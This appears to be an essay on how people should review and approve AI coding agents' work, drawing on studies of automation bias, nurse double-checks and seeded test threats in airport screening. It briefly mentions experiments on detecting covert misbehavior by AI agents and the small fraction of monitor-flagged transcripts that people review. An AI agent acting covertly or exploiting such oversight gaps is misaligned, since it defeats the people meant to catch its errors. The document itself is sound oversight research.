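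With the test account, the approver can try to open a file herself. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* distinguishes between explaining why work might be right and giving the reviewer a practical way to find out that it is wrong. For a change to access rules, it suggests testing a table of users and the actions the system should deny them. The maze experiments also support making answers easy to check.

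The page has no green ticks because such ticks may have made people more confident in an AI agent's wrong answers. It also leaves out the machine's overall recommendation because fact-checkers handled an AI's mistakes better when they saw its evidence without its verdict. Software fills in a fixed template from the test records, since language models often exaggerate when they write summaries freely.

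The remaining choices are based only on judgment, including stating the downsides of refusal, keeping everything to one page and using two years of past defects. Nobody has tested the whole page, and parts that help on their own could distract the approver from each other.

### Recording a view before seeing the verdict

An approver can skim a good page as easily as a bad one, so the team also needs a procedure:

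1. The approver reads the page without the machine's recommendation. She opens the evidence on the permission failures and on one area chosen at random from those that passed.
2. She answers a question about that evidence, then records whether she would approve the release and how confident she is.
3. The page reveals the machine's recommendation and the reasons for it.
4. If she changes her decision, she writes down which evidence changed her mind. The system keeps both decisions.

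Recording a decision first is a form of cognitive forcing, which reduced over-reliance in the experiment on healthier meals. *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026) offers some further support. It tested people on 122 items that an AI model was unsure about. Seeing the model's top answers helped people when the model was right but not when it was wrong, and they adopted its wrong answers more often than not. This pattern did not appear when people worked on smaller parts of the problem without seeing the model's answers.

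The order has a drawback. *First Impressions* (2026) found that AI summaries of user reviews influenced people most when they read the summary first, and that people who had already read the reviews often did not revise their opinion. This is useful when the machine is wrong, but an approver who has overlooked something may also ignore a correct warning. The page therefore shows known failures from the start and holds back only the overall recommendation.

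The approver's confidence is worth recording because it indicates when she is likely to defer. *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026) examined 206 cases in which a person's first answer differed from the AI's. People switched to the AI's answer 81.8% of the time when they were least confident and 35.9% when they were most confident. The analysis covered only 27 people, and it does not show that recording confidence improves decisions.

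The question in step 2 should be specific. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) cites a study of 36 people overseeing a coding agent, who were confident but missed hidden defects because they ran generic checks. A box labeled "I have reviewed this" would not prevent that. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* suggests asking which access boundary changed and which denied attempt shows that the boundary is still closed. An approver could copy last week's answer, but it would be harder to answer honestly without looking than to tick the box.

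The records also show how often the approver and the machine disagree. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) argues that someone who never overrides a machine known to make errors is not reviewing. This is too strict when there are few decisions. If a machine is wrong in 1% of cases, there is about a 60% chance that it makes no errors in 50 decisions, so even a perfect reviewer might have nothing to override.

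### The cost, and when to do less

Suppose the full procedure takes 25 minutes and the one-line version takes two. For a team with ten releases a day, the difference is nearly four hours of an approver's time. Approvers may also start typing meaningless answers if they have to follow the full procedure for trivial changes.

A lighter procedure seems reasonable when the team can easily undo the release, the release cannot expose private data or move money, and every planned check ran. The approver could then read only the failures and the coverage line, or software could approve the release and people could examine a random sample afterwards. These conditions are a judgment, but some evidence supports concentrating human effort on selected cases. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* cites an experiment by Kale and colleagues on detecting covert misbehavior by AI agents. Having people examine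 selected cases improved detection by about 15% over blanket oversight at the same 1% false alarm rate. The gain might differ for ordinary software.

A team may also need to skip the procedure in an emergency, for example to fix a security flaw that attackers are already using. The monograph recommends recording who was responsible, the reason, the scope of the exception, the evidence available and what must happen afterwards. An ordinary deadline is a poor reason to skip the procedure. In a pathology study by Rosbach and colleagues, described in the monograph, time pressure made errors from automation bias more severe, though not more frequent.

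### Asking for a second signature

For riskier releases, a team might require two approvers. Many hospitals have done something similar for decades, requiring two nurses to check a medicine before a patient receives it. In an independent double-check, each nurse works out separately whether the medicine and dose are right. In a primed double-check, one nurse tells the other what to expect, so the second nurse may just confirm it.

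Westbrook (2026), in *Outdated, overused and ineffective*, describes two studies by her team. In the first, observers watched 298 nurses give more than 5,100 doses at a children's hospital. The hospital required independent double-checks for nearly 70% of the doses, but only 1% of those doses received one, while about 93% received a primed check. Nurses made 72 errors per 100 doses with a double-check and 71 per 100 without a complete one. They made fewer errors when they chose to double-check a medicine that did not require it, perhaps because they used the check when they felt unsure. The study included too few independent checks to show whether they work.

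In the second study, 82 nurses looked for planted errors in a simulation. They found 77.7% of the errors with independent double-checks and 66.3% with single checks, but only nurses with at least five years' experience benefited from double-checking. Individual nurses were also about 10% less likely to find an error when working in a pair than when checking alone. Westbrook attributes this to social loafing, the tendency to make less effort when others share the task.

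Westbrook wants hospitals to stop requiring double-checks and let nurses decide when they need one. She cites an American intensive care unit that dropped the requirement for high-risk medicines and saw no increase in errors or deaths among 4,417 children over 40 months. The case against primed checks is strong. Independent checks helped experienced nurses in the simulation, so the case against them depends more on nurses' reports that they were not feasible on busy wards.

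Other research also suggests that a rule requiring two signatures tends to produce the signatures without ensuring a proper check. *Understanding the informal aspects of medication processes to maintain patient safety*, an ethnography of children's wards, found that nurses used primed checks to satisfy such a rule, and called the process "performative at best". One nurse saw no need to repeat the whole process for an unchanged dose, because "it was right on Wednesday, it's still right today". In *Nurses' Adherence to Double‐Checking*, Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2026) reviewed 14 studies and found that interruptions, heavy workloads and the lack of a second nurse hindered double-checking. They recommend reserving the requirement for higher-risk situations and providing enough staff to meet it.

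An approver who receives a release marked "approved by Priya" is primed to agree. The software should instead give both approvers the same page and hide each decision until both have recorded one. They could still talk beforehand or rely on each other to be careful, so the team still needs to measure whether the second approver catches anything the first misses.

### False weapons in real bags

When nearly every release is sound, approval records do not show whether approvers would notice a fault. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* gives an example in which 2% of items are defective. A random sample of 100 would contain about two defects, so a single miss would change the measured detection rate by 50 percentage points. A team can learn more by planting known defects, called seeded faults, in the review queue.

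Airports have tested screeners with fake threats for years, because real bombs are extremely rare. A system called threat image projection adds prerecorded images of bombs, guns and knives to X-ray scans of 1% to 4% of passengers' bags. A screener who suspects a threat presses a button and learns immediately whether the system added it. If so, the image disappears and the screener examines the bag again.

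In *Reliability and validity of threat image projection data*, Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues analyzed nearly 1.2 million planted images seen by 728 screeners at a European airport. Screeners who found more planted images also did better in covert tests, in which people tried to smuggle real prohibited items through security. But screeners found about 79% of the real items, a smaller share than of the planted images, so a screener who finds 90% of planted images will probably catch fewer than 90% of real threats.

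The scores also need a lot of data. About 100 images per screener were enough to roughly separate stronger and weaker performers, as long as the images were hard enough. For decisions that affect individuals, such as ordering retraining, Buser and colleagues recommend greater reliability, which took 159 to 324 images. The most images were needed when average scores were high, because screeners then differed less in skill and luck explained more of the differences in their scores.

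These results show that planted images can measure detection, but the study had no comparison group without them, so it can't show whether they improve detection. Screeners found a growing share of the images over the four years, perhaps only because they became familiar with them.

### Objections to planting faults

One objection to planted tests is that people learn to spot fakes instead of real threats. Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger (2025), in *Evaluating Artifact Effects in Threat Image Projection for X-Ray Baggage Screening*, tested 83 screeners on a set of 600 images. In about one image in six, the planted item was easier to find because it lay at an odd angle to the things around it. They estimate that removing this flaw would raise the miss rate only from 11.7% to 12.8%. Including easy bags was a bigger problem, because detection was about 10 percentage points lower without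 the images of uncluttered bags and trays, and a terrorist would probably choose a cluttered bag.

Planted faults can also change what people expect. Buser and colleagues warn that screeners who only encounter planted threats may assume a bag is safe once the system reports that it planted nothing there. This is partly why they recommend continuing covert tests. An approver might similarly dismiss a real fault as another test, or find the planted fault and stop looking for real ones.

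Approvers may also resent being deceived. The airport's screeners knew that the system monitored them, and a team can likewise tell approvers that it plants faults, without saying where. It should reveal each fault as soon as the approver has decided, then ask her to review the release again with the fault removed. It must also keep planted faults from reaching customers, for example by putting them in a copy that nobody can deploy. How well these precautions would preserve approvers' goodwill is unknown.

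### Planted faults in code, medicine and AI oversight

In code review and medicine, researchers have used planted faults mostly in experiments, such as those by Tufano and colleagues and Westbrook's team, rather than in daily work.

Planted faults can easily be too obvious. *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?* (2026) describes a set of 100 errors, ten in each of ten research papers, for testing AI reviewers. The first errors were so basic that the AI models found them too easily. Making good ones required deleting text as well as inserting mistakes. One deletion, for example, was the sentence explaining how the researchers calculated their main measure. A good fault for a sign-off page might therefore be an omission, such as leaving the 12 password-reset checks out of the list of checks that did not run.

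Planted faults could also help AI companies test how well they oversee their own agents. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues, 2026) reports that Anthropic's automated monitors flag roughly 100,000 transcripts a week, of which people review about 50. Giving planted faults directly to the human reviewers would test only this last step, but the company could plant them before the monitors run to also measure how many never reach a person.

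### Comparing two pages

Seeded faults can show how well approvers do with the current page. To test whether a new page is better, a team can randomly assign approvers to the one-line version or the full version and give both groups the same past or invented releases. The releases should include four kinds of case.

| Release | Summary | Correct decision |
|---|---|---|
| Sound | Correct | Approve |
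| Sound | Reports a problem that does not exist | Approve |
| Faulty | Reports the fault | Refuse |
| Faulty | Leaves out the fault | Refuse |

The last kind matters most for false reassurance, and the experiment by Hossain and colleagues did not include it. The fault must be visible somewhere in the linked evidence so that a careful approver could find it. A third group could receive all the full page's facts as a plain log, which would show whether any benefit came from the layout or just the extra information.

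The team should report the unsafe approval rate separately for correct and wrong summaries, along with the legitimate approval rate and the time taken. Overall accuracy alone can miss a change in how readily people approve. *Same Performance, Hidden Bias* (2026) compared AI aids that recommended an answer with aids built around hypotheses. Overall performance was similar, but the recommendations changed how readily people said yes without making them better at telling when yes was correct.

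These experiments need to be large. Hossain's volunteers made 120 decisions on unsafe requests with each display, and did about 8 percentage points better with the statement of consequences than with the log. To have an 80% chance of detecting a true difference of that size, an experiment would need about 450 such decisions per display, and more if each person makes several. A small team could still detect a very large improvement. It should also repeat the test after a few months, since the benefit of showing fact-checkers only the evidence seemed to disappear with practice.

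### Eighteen out of twenty

Suppose the team plants 20 faults over several months and its approvers find 18. The detection rate is 90%, and the unsafe approval rate for these releases is 10%. To see how precise the 90% is, the team can look for every true rate r that is reasonably compatible with it:

|0.90 − r| ≤ 1.96 × √(r(1 − r)/20)

The square root is the typical chance variation in a sample of 20, and 1.96 is the usual multiplier for 95% confidence. The condition holds for detection rates from about 70% to 97%, so approvers might be missing anywhere from one fault in 30 to nearly one in three. If they had found 180 of 200, the interval would be 85% to 93%. Planting 200 faults at one a week would take nearly four years, so most teams will have to pool results from all their approvers and should not use them to rank individuals.

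The 90% detection rate also gives a rough estimate of how many real faults got through. If the approvers found nine real faults in the same period, a 90% rate suggests they missed about one. At 70%, they would have missed about four. This estimate assumes that real faults are as easy to find as planted ones, and the airport results suggest they may be harder.

The team can test that assumption by tracking real defects. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (2026) proposes recording how serious each defect is and whether people found it during review, after review but before release, or after release. If approvers keep finding 90% of planted faults while customers report a growing number of serious defects, the planted faults have probably become too easy or too familiar, or the real defects have changed.
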